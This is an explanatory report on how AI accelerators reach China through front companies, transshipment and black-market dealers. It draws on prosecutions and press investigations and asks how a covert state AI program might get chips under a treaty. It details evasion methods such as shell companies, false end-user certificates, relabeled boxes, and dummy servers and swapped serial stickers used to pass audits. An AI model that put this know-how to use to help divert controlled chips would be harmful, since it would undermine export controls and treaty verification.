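# Smuggling and black-market acquisition of AI accelerators for a covert program

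## What AI accelerators are, who sells them and which exports are restricted

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. The best-known accelerators come from the American company Nvidia. A large AI project needs tens of thousands of accelerators. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still supplied Chinese buyers, probably with several hundred thousand chips by the end of 2025. A smuggler typically buys the chips in a country where the sale is legal, in the name of a company that poses as the user, and then sends them on.

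The same trade could supply a government's covert program, meaning an AI project that a state hides from other states or from treaty inspectors. A state might run one if a treaty limited AI development, or if the countries that make advanced chips refused to sell to it. The program would need chips that the inspectors do not know about. The question is how many it could get from smugglers, front companies and second-hand dealers, and how many fewer it could get if other states could check where chips are and who owns them.

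### Chips, modules and servers

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an accelerator performs thousands of these multiplications at the same time. The silicon itself is about the size of a large postage stamp. The manufacturer packages it with stacks of fast memory and mounts the package on a circuit board, and the result is a module, which one person can carry. Counts of "chips" in this field are really counts of modules. (A module of Nvidia's B200 contains two pieces of silicon and still counts as one chip.)

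A server builder, such as Supermicro or Dell, puts four or eight modules into a server with ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and fans. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 modules weighs about 130 kilograms, so it travels as freight. It draws up to 10 kilowatts, and running more than a few requires a data center. Nvidia also sells some accelerators as cards that fit an ordinary server, and some of its newer chips in cabinets of 72.

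Accelerators differ widely in computing power, so analysts convert counts of them to H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of a single H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" means that the chip carries out every multiplication, whereas vendors' headline figures often assume that it skips zeros. The A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, performs about 624 trillion of these operations a second, and the H100 about 1,979 trillion. One A100 is therefore worth 0.315 H100e, and 400 of them come to 126 H100e, the figure Epoch AI gives for one small smuggling case.

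Newer chips can each count as more than one H100e. In a much larger case on the same list, 50,000 chips, about four-fifths of them B200s, amount to some 111,000 H100e, which implies roughly 2.5 H100e per B200. A smuggler who moves 400 B200s instead of 400 A100s has a similar number of modules to hide but delivers about eight times the computing capacity.

The H100e unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which matter for large models. The H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, even though it has much more memory. The H20, which Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100e. That understates its usefulness for running trained models, where fast memory often matters more than arithmetic speed.

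### From the designer to the data center

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no chip factory, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the silicon under contract. TSMC knows how many chips it has made for each designer, but it does not deal with the chips' end users.

Most of the finished modules go to server builders. Nvidia knows how many each builder took, and it sells to some large customers directly, but for most machines its own sales records don't show who bought the server from the builder. The builder knows more, because it has a purchase order with a company's name on it, a delivery address, and often a service contract. But its records don't show whether the buyer keeps the server, resells it, or moves it to another site.

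Smaller customers rarely deal with the builder. They buy from a reseller, which buys from a distributor, a wholesaler that holds stock for many resellers. The distributor sees the reseller's orders but has to rely on the reseller to say who the customers are. The reseller does meet a customer, but that customer may be a front company, which poses as the real buyer. Many front companies are shell companies, with little or no business of their own. Even an honest end customer may not be the user, because data-center operators rent out their machines, and then only the operator knows who holds the account.

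Sellers can choose to look further down the chain. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, a Chinese broker's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. But such an inspection covers one place on one day, and no common record tracks the machine from owner to owner.

This gap makes diversion possible. Diversion means sending a chip to a place or user other than the one declared at sale. It often involves transshipment, which means routing goods through a third country, in this case to hide their final destination. Nobody has built the alternative, a verified supply chain in which somebody records and checks every AI chip from manufacture to destruction.

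### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. An exporter of a controlled chip needs a license from BIS. For some destinations BIS applies a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over them under its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology.

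BIS issued its first general controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of links to other chips. The performance measure, now called total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. The A100's TPP is 624 × 8, or 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full computing performance but had slower links, so it could legally sell both to China.

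A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published on 25 October 2023, dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance relative to chip area, so the A800 and H800 now needed a license too. Nvidia then designed the H20 to meet the new limits. Introduced in 2024, it has a TPP of about 2,400, and Chinese customers bought almost $18 billion worth of it, or around 220,000 H100e by Epoch AI's count.

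In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on the H20 as well. It lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then limited H20 imports, so legal sales did not simply resume. Also in 2025, the new administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the previous administration had issued in January and that BIS never enforced.

The next change loosened the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, the agency reviews exports of the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to China and Macau case by case. Stronger chips such as the B200 stayed under the presumption of denial. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, set out what an exporter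 has to accept in return:

- Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to users in the United States, and they may not delay American orders.
- The exporter must identify the users, and the license restricts resale and forbids unauthorized remote use by third parties.
- The chips must pass through a US testing laboratory on their way from Taiwan, which lets the United States collect a 25 percent tariff.

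Tang and Tran report that some researchers thought these terms would allow Chinese companies to buy almost a million H200s. Actual trade has been far smaller. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report published by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing was by then issuing import licenses case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. Chinese policy therefore accounted for a good part of the limit on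 legal imports in 2026, so a shortage in China can't be assumed to result from American controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, tightened export controls again by requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The agency considers diversion unusually likely in all five countries. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and created the first general control on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad.

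Congress may go further. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip-export bills in the annual defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which include the B200, for at least 18 months. As of 4 December the bills had not passed, and H200 exports could still be licensed case by case.

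### Legal import, rental and smuggling

A Chinese company that wants computing capacity from American chips can import them under a license, buy the same chips smuggled in without one, or rent time over the internet on chips that stay abroad, for example in a Malaysian data center. The distinction between smuggling and rental matters a good deal for a covert program. Epoch AI counts only hardware that physically entered China, although people often group rental with smuggling as "evasion".

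Until recently the law also treated the two very differently. In April 2026 Epoch AI described rental by Chinese customers as generally permitted, subject to restrictions on certain uses and on blacklisted parties. Under the November rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one data center or across several that work as a unit. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 eight-module servers. Data centers that already served such customers above that level have 90 days,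 until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies run, are exempt. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so the status of past deals is not settled.

A customer could try to stay under any such threshold by splitting its work across many small rentals. Experts whom Tang and Tran consulted before the rule came out estimated that if a customer can split a job across ten clusters, regulators would have to set the threshold ten times lower to catch it. Tang and Tran also warn that tighter rental limits could push some buyers back to hardware, and so to smuggling. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes the opposite worry, that hardware restrictions drive Chinese customers to rented machines in Southeast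 Asia. Both effects are plausible, and figures for smuggled hardware will change with the rental rules even if smugglers operate as before.

Renting is risky for a covert program because the provider meters usage and can cut customers off at any moment, and the machines are in a country whose government may cooperate with inspectors. A state might still rent through intermediaries for early or harmless-looking work. But a project that must stay secret for years and survive a breakdown in relations with its suppliers needs machines it controls, so the physical trade matters most here.

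### Why evidence on export controls bears on a treaty

Export controls are one country's rules about sales to buyers abroad, and the buyer's government has made no commitments under them. A treaty would bind that government too, and could require it to declare its chips and admit inspectors. Other chip-producing countries would have to police their own exports in the same way.

No treaty limits AI chips yet, so there are no cases of treaty evasion to study. The closest precedent is chip smuggling to China. A covert program would want the same modules and servers, would find them through the same builders and resellers, and could hire brokers who have already smuggled them. Indictments and press investigations since 2023 have documented the brokers' methods in some detail, including quantities and prices.

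The comparison is weakest on the buyer's side of the border. As Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, and dealers there advertise so openly that reporters can phone them to ask about stock. Under a treaty, the same dealers would be breaking their own country's law unless they were selling to their government. American officials also have few ways to check what happens to a chip once it is in China. Tang and Tran call such checks "structurally very difficult", even for chips that BIS has licensed. Treaty inspectors with a right of entry could do better, depending on their budget and how much the host state let them see.

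These differences suggest that a covert program under a treaty would obtain fewer chips than Chinese buyers have. A state's resources might increase that number, since a government can pay more than a private broker and can use its own officials and companies as cover. A covert program would also have to hide its servers for as long as it ran them, whereas a Chinese company that buys smuggled servers needs secrecy mainly until they cross the border.

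## Buying through front companies and shipping through Southeast Asia

Until 19 November 2026, American companies could sell H100 servers to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand without a license, but sending the same servers on to China was illegal. Smugglers therefore had to disguise sales to Chinese buyers as sales to Southeast Asian ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, describes well-established methods for doing this, and prosecutors have since supplied many of the details.

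### From shell company to Shenzhen

The smuggler starts with a company in a country where the sale is legal. Grunewald and Fist note that anyone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to work out its purpose. The company also has to look like a plausible customer. A March 2026 press release from the US Department of Justice, *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, includes text messages in which one alleged smuggler tells another that a seller wants details of customers and revenue, and the other replies that he faked them weeks ago.

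Next the company names an end user, the organization that will supposedly run the chips. The man who had faked his company details allegedly signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" for one order, stating that the servers were not bound for China, and an "End User Certification" for another. It is easy to lie on these forms, so they only help if the seller checks them.

The order then goes to a server builder, distributor or reseller, and the money comes from China, often indirectly. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston-area company, Hao Global, received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. In *Criminal Complaint*, a BIS agent's sworn statement about the same network, Fox (2025) adds that some of the money reached a Houston company (evidently Hao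 Global) through front companies. The network also used straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for a hidden customer. Some claimed the chips were for use in the United States, which would not require an export license.

Smugglers may disguise the goods before export. In May 2025 an undercover agent visited a warehouse in New Jersey and watched two workers stick preprinted labels over Nvidia's product codes. The labels read "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand, and labels on the boxes described the contents as an "Adapter Group". Fox found that a New York shipping company had been filing export declarations for "adapters" that left the control classification blank and listed a freight facility near Toronto's airport as the destination. The named exporter's Colorado address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of the company. Other smugglers have labeled their shipments as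 tea or toys, according to press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected.

Smugglers do not need to disguise the chips when the declared destination requires no license. *San Gabriel Man Charged in $300M China Smuggling Case* (2026) describes a shipment of 27 servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The packing list showed that the servers contained export-controlled chips, and the alleged lie was only about where they would end up.

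The goods go from the transit country to China, either directly or through Hong Kong. People in the trade told the Financial Times that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped servers or processors to Hong Kong and then took them across the border to Shenzhen. Taiwan can also be a stop. In the $2.5 billion case involving a Supermicro co-founder, prosecutors allege that servers assembled in the United States passed through Taiwan to another company, which repackaged them for China.

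Smugglers can ship baseboards instead of whole servers. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds the GPU modules, and it is much smaller than a complete server and easier to pass off as something else. The most valuable goods in the New Jersey warehouse were 91 baseboards with eight H200 modules each. Grunewald and Fist also found Chinese retailers advertising servers from Chinese makers with banned Nvidia chips inside, which suggests that modules arrive separately and local companies supply the rest.

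The November 2026 licensing rule blocks the simplest version of this route, since sales to most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a license too. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so one Malaysian company can't freely resell to another. Smugglers could respond by declaring a different destination country or an American customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security has kept the option of adding countries to the list, and has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. It is too early to say how much these steps will reduce the trade rather than move it elsewhere.

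### The order for 2,400 H100s

The best description of a large successful purchase comes from The Information, a technology news site that reported on several cases in 2024. Its reporters interviewed eight smugglers, as well as Nvidia employees and authorized distributors, and reviewed procurement documents. Grunewald and Fist retell one of the cases step by step.

A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center to hold the chips after delivery in case Nvidia's staff came to check. This is apparently the order that triggered the on-site inspection mentioned earlier. The chips left for China some weeks after they arrived.

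The 2,400 H100s fill 300 eight-module servers, which weigh roughly 39 metric tons in total and would draw up to 3 megawatts if all were running. The broker therefore needed a real data center with plenty of free space, but only for a few weeks, and the rent must have been small compared with the value of the order.

No court has tested this account, and part of it relies on people who benefit from sounding competent. The documents and the interviews on the seller's side make it more credible than a dealer's boast. In this account, the buyer did not need smuggling experience because the broker provided the company, the cover site and the onward shipment as a service.

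### Small purchases and large orders

Some smugglers order tens or hundreds of chips at a time through a shell company, while others pose as a cloud provider or data-center operator, which would have a reason to buy thousands. Small orders attract less attention, and a smuggler can absorb the loss of one. But every purchase needs its own supplier, paperwork and shipment. A buyer who wanted 100,000 chips would need 500 shipments of 200 chips each, or about 42 orders the size of the one in The Information's report.

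A large order needs a much better cover story than a small one. A company that appears to be a cloud provider can have an office, staff and even working machines, and a seller has a commercial incentive to want its business. US prosecutors allege that companies owned by a Chinese national concealed orders placed for Megaspeed, a Singapore-linked company, and for customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

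The two forms overlap. Paperwork that agents found in the New Jersey warehouse included an invoice for 100 H200s in the name of an Australian company and shipping documents from a retailer in Massachusetts. Fox also traced purchases by the Houston company to the same logistics chain. Each seller would have seen what looked like a separate, fairly modest sale, but Fox describes a single Hong Kong logistics company and its Shenzhen affiliate as being behind the buying. A state could organize its purchases this way, and a seller who looked only at its own orders would miss the total.

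### The prosecuted cases compared

Prosecutors often give a dollar value but not the number of chips, so the number has to be estimated from known prices. A purchase order in the Thai case below covers 232 servers for $61.8 million, and the 27 servers sent to Kuala Lumpur cost about $7.6 million. If each server held eight chips, the price was $33,000 to $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The Information's buyer paid $50,000 per chip. A million dollars therefore buys roughly 20 to 30 chips of the H100's generation, and the estimates marked "est." in the table use that range.

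| Case | Chips or value | Period | Route | Point of failure | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s delivered; ten H100 machines and 50 H200s stopped | Sept. 2023 to Nov. 2025 | Florida, then Malaysia and Thailand | US agents disrupted the third and fourth shipments | Four people charged; one guilty plea reported in Dec. 2026 |
| Hao Global | $160 million exported or attempted (est. 3,200 to 4,800 chips) | Oct. 2024 to May 2025 | United States, then Singapore and Malaysia | Raid on a New Jersey warehouse | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
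| ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars | Oct. 2022 to July 2025 | California to China | Arrests after almost three years | Charges against two men |
| Singapore fraud case | $390 million (est. 7,800 to 11,700 chips) | Arrests in early 2025 | Singapore to Malaysia; later destination unproven | Singapore police investigation | Allegations against three men |
| False Thai end user | 750 servers, $170 million; none delivered | Oct. 2023 to early 2024 | California to Thailand (planned) | Checks by the seller and the chip maker | Charges against three men |
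| Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million (est. 6,000 to 9,000 chips) | 2023 to 2024 | Los Angeles, then Malaysia and Singapore | No interception reported; arrest in Oct. 2026 | Indictment of the owner |

Janford is the smallest case in the table and the easiest to follow. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), the Tampa company called itself a realtor but never took part in a real-estate transaction. It allegedly bought its chips from an electronics company in Alabama and received over $3.89 million from China. FOX 13 Tampa Bay's *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* adds that the recipients in Malaysia and Thailand were also fronts. A realtor buying data-center chips is an obvious warning sign, but prosecutors say the supplier was part of the conspiracy,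 so nobody at the point of sale would have acted on it. Axelbank (2026), in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*, reports that a Tampa man who used the fake office has admitted export violations.

The Hao Global case is better established, because Hsu and his company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. The US Department of Justice describes the $160 million as the value of goods that Hsu and others "exported and attempted to export", though CyberScoop takes the plea agreement to mean that the company sold that amount to Chinese businesses. The destinations also included Hong Kong and other places, so the figure is not the value of the chips that reached China. In the wider investigation, American authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia equipment and cash, including about $30.3 million of equipment from the New Jersey warehouse.

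When agents removed that equipment, the owners assumed that the undercover agent had stolen it and offered him $1 million for its return. Six inspectors arrived with an inventory in English and Mandarin, opened the boxes and counted the contents. The money came through, and the next morning three trucks arrived, followed by BIS personnel. At least four of the inspectors worked for the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. Its president, Benlin Yuan, is one of the two men in the December 2025 announcement who were charged but not convicted. The owners could find $1 million and a team of inspectors in the United States within a week, but they don't seem to have seriously considered that the government might have their chips.

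In the Thai case, the seller's checks worked. In January 2024, after the buyers had paid more than $20 million, one of them asked the server company to copy two partners into an email about its compliance review. The company replied that one partner's business was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the list. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the end user. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the seller put the order on hold and refunded the payment, and that BIS had received an anonymous tip with screenshots of the emails. A second attempt in April 2024, under another Thai company's name, also failed. Nvidia told CRN that the case shows its checks work, but these buyers had not arranged for anyone in Thailand to answer emails. The Malaysian broker in The Information's case had prepared a website, an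 email address and a data center.

Earthmade Computer, near Los Angeles, allegedly had far more success with a similar story. Its owner is accused of giving American manufacturers false papers about permissible end users, and the company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. In March 2024, a co-conspirator allegedly emailed a Malaysian government official that the 27 servers had gone on to a buyer in China, but the payments continued for another seven months. Kovar (2026) notes in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* that Earthmade openly offered a wide range of Supermicro-based servers on its website, so unlike Janford, it had an ordinary business as cover.

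The Earthmade case may also involve purchases by a state. In the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official alleges that the owner sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of technology to the Chinese government. The reported details of the indictment, however, mention only a China-based buyer for the 27 servers. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the Janford indictment, China's military wanted the chips for weapons design, but the Justice Department's summary describes more generally what China seeks from such technology. Neither case yet provides good public evidence that a government placed the orders.

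Less is public about ALX Solutions, a California company. *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that two Chinese citizens allegedly used it to export chips from October 2022, the month the controls began, until July 2025. If that is right, a small company with premises in the United States exported chips illegally for almost three years. In Singapore, police arrested three men on suspicion of misrepresenting the final destination of servers sent to Malaysia. Under Singaporean law, that is an offense against the supplier, and prosecutors can prove it without showing that the servers reached China.

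### What American prosecutions leave out

Nearly all of these cases have an American seller, warehouse or defendant, because American investigators can act mainly within the United States. Grunewald and Fist count six BIS export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments also restrict what BIS can investigate inside China. A server assembled in Taiwan, sold to a Malaysian shell company and shipped on to Shenzhen does not have to enter the United States, and if everyone involved stays in Asia, American courts may have no one to try.

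The American sample can miss cases like one in Taiwan, where prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, a newer generation than any in the table. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors consider a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan the "central figure", and that Supermicro employees are also among the accused. Checks on customers are a weak defense if the seller's own staff are helping the buyer. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers allegedly entered China, or 592 chips at eight per server.

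Press investigations cover more cases, but with less certainty. Besides the 2,400 H100s, Grunewald and Fist list another order worth $103 million. They also cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. The price, about $33,000 per chip, is close to those in the American purchase orders. The Russian case suggests that the method does not depend on China's trading networks.

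Prosecutions are also slow. Charges over the Thai order of October 2023 came in March 2026, and the Earthmade indictment came almost two years after the last payments it describes. Most schemes that began in 2026 are not yet publicly known, nor are most purchases of the newest chips.

Readers also can't use the table to estimate how often shipments get caught. Investigations often start with a seized shipment or a suspicious order, so failed attempts are probably overrepresented. A smuggler whose papers satisfied the seller, and whose partners all stayed outside the United States, would appear in this record only if someone revealed the scheme.

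## How diverted servers passed audits and inspections

Before a server company accepts a foreign order, it collects the buyer's company documents and end-user certificate and checks the names against government watch lists. US companies need a license to sell to anyone on the main American list, the Entity List, and BIS usually denies it. After delivery, the seller may send someone to inspect the servers. Prosecutors allege that one group of smugglers got billions of dollars' worth of servers past such checks in 2024 and 2025, with help from inside a server builder.

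### What sellers check and what counts as "knowledge"

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes current customer checks as mostly collecting documents to confirm that the buyer is not a front for a restricted user. Sellers could also use specialized platforms to search corporate filings for hidden owners, and compare the declared use of the chips with the buyer's line of business. But these checks happen before the sale, so they can't show where the servers are a year later.

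Nvidia and the server builders are legally responsible for what a reseller does with the chips only if they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert them. Under the export regulations, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and officials can infer knowledge from a seller's conscious disregard of the facts. Under BIS guidance, a seller who notices a "red flag", such as an order that doesn't fit the buyer's stated needs, has to inquire further. Sellers also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods.

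A seller that asks reasonable questions and gets plausible answers has usually done enough, so it has little reason to ask about its customer's customers. Further questions take time and may turn up a red flag that ends the sale. The next company in the chain may also be abroad and unwilling to share its records. Foreign resellers are liable too, because American export law still applies to the goods once they are abroad. BIS can fine these resellers on its own authority, but a criminal trial requires an arrest and often an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald consider tracing every resale infeasible and would limit document checks to direct sales by US companies and their subsidiaries.

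Sellers point to this distance when chips go missing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that diversion probably came from his "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Lenovo, which sold to Hao Global, told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a buyer that falsified its identity and paperwork. That buyer had initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, considerably more than the estimate in the table above.

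### The Supermicro case

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers built by Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Supermicro put Liaw and Chang on leave and stopped using Sun as a contractor. Prosecutors have not charged the company, which says the men broke its policies. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, so apart from Sun's plea, the account below is allegation.

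According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the scheme depended on a Southeast Asian company that the indictment calls Company-1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told Company-1's executives to place the orders in the company's name. The servers often went through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China.

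Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China in about three weeks, between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers in the Kuala Lumpur shipment cost about $280,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 1,800 servers with 14,500 chips, six times the order in The Information's report. Newer models cost more, so the true number may be lower. Prosecutors have not said how much of the remaining $2 billion had reached China.

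The size of these purchases drew attention inside Supermicro, and its compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1 control access during audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to make it appear that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

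The auditors also had to see servers, so for a Supermicro audit in August 2025 the conspirators allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas. The real servers had already gone to China. The conspirators later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial-number stickers, then packing the replicas into Supermicro boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is unclear whether the inspectors were deceived.

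Serial-number stickers are weak evidence because anyone who receives a real server can move or copy its label. The false end-user records and leases were also weak evidence because Company-1 and its partners inside Supermicro produced them. The audit was also late. By August, the servers in the $510 million shipments had been gone for about three months, so a stricter auditor could have exposed the scheme but probably not recovered the chips.

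### The order placed through a Japanese company

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) names a new defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and says the conspirators acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Shao, a Chinese citizen who is now a fugitive, allegedly financed the purchases and arranged shipment to China. One of his companies develops components for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times.

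The new indictment shows how a seller's attempt to block a customer can fail. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), which relays reporting by the Associated Press and CNBC, says that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked him to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. The compliance team had identified a risky customer, but its hold covered only orders in Megaspeed's name, and a senior vice president was allegedly willing to sell under another name.

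Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025. In July, Liaw allegedly texted Shao that Supermicro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked him to order 256 quickly. Neither Nvidia nor BIS would have seen such an arrangement from outside.

### Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count

Megaspeed rents out computing capacity, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba is the tenant at many of its Southeast Asian sites, according to MEXC. Renting to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time, so Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had a legitimate reason to buy chips in bulk. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's purchases since 2023 at more than 136,000 GPUs, worth $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

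Investigators have had trouble finding all of the chips that Megaspeed imported. Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to the company, and Bloomberg found that this count was 50,000 lower than the number imported, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). That leaves about 86,000 chips in Nvidia's count. Epoch AI also cites Bloomberg's reporting as suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported.

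The 50,000 figure is not a count of smuggled chips, since new data centers often have equipment waiting for installation. Nvidia told Bloomberg in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Nvidia had also told Washington that it visited eight data-center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the discrepancy.

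Government inspectors had seen warning signs earlier. BIS inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian data center in late 2024, according to Tom's Hardware. A letter from Senator Cotton's office describes controlled chips still in boxes at a Malaysian data center, and near-empty offices whose few employees rarely saw the company's executives. Those observations are consistent with either a fast-growing company or a front company. The superseding indictment is stronger evidence because it quotes private messages about disguised orders. However, it charges neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia, and no court has tested its allegations.

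Megaspeed says it follows all applicable regulations, including US export controls, and is conducting an internal inquiry. Nvidia has repeatedly said that it found no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed this, citing reports that Megaspeed's chips had turned up in Shanghai.

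Nvidia had a commercial interest in Megaspeed, a large customer it audited, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a personal conflict as well. He has acknowledged a relationship from late 2024 to early 2026 with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025. US officials reportedly suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies the espionage claims, Jensen Huang says he did not believe them, and the indictment alleges no wrongdoing by her. If the suspicion is correct, Megaspeed may be the closest known case to state-directed buying.

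### When enquiries stopped sales

Some of Nvidia's checks did stop sales before delivery. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House committees that Nvidia had blocked several prospective Supermicro deals after looking beyond its direct customer to who would buy the servers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Lawyer Says He Told Huang Right Away About Megaspeed Sales Block* (2026), which relays CNBC.

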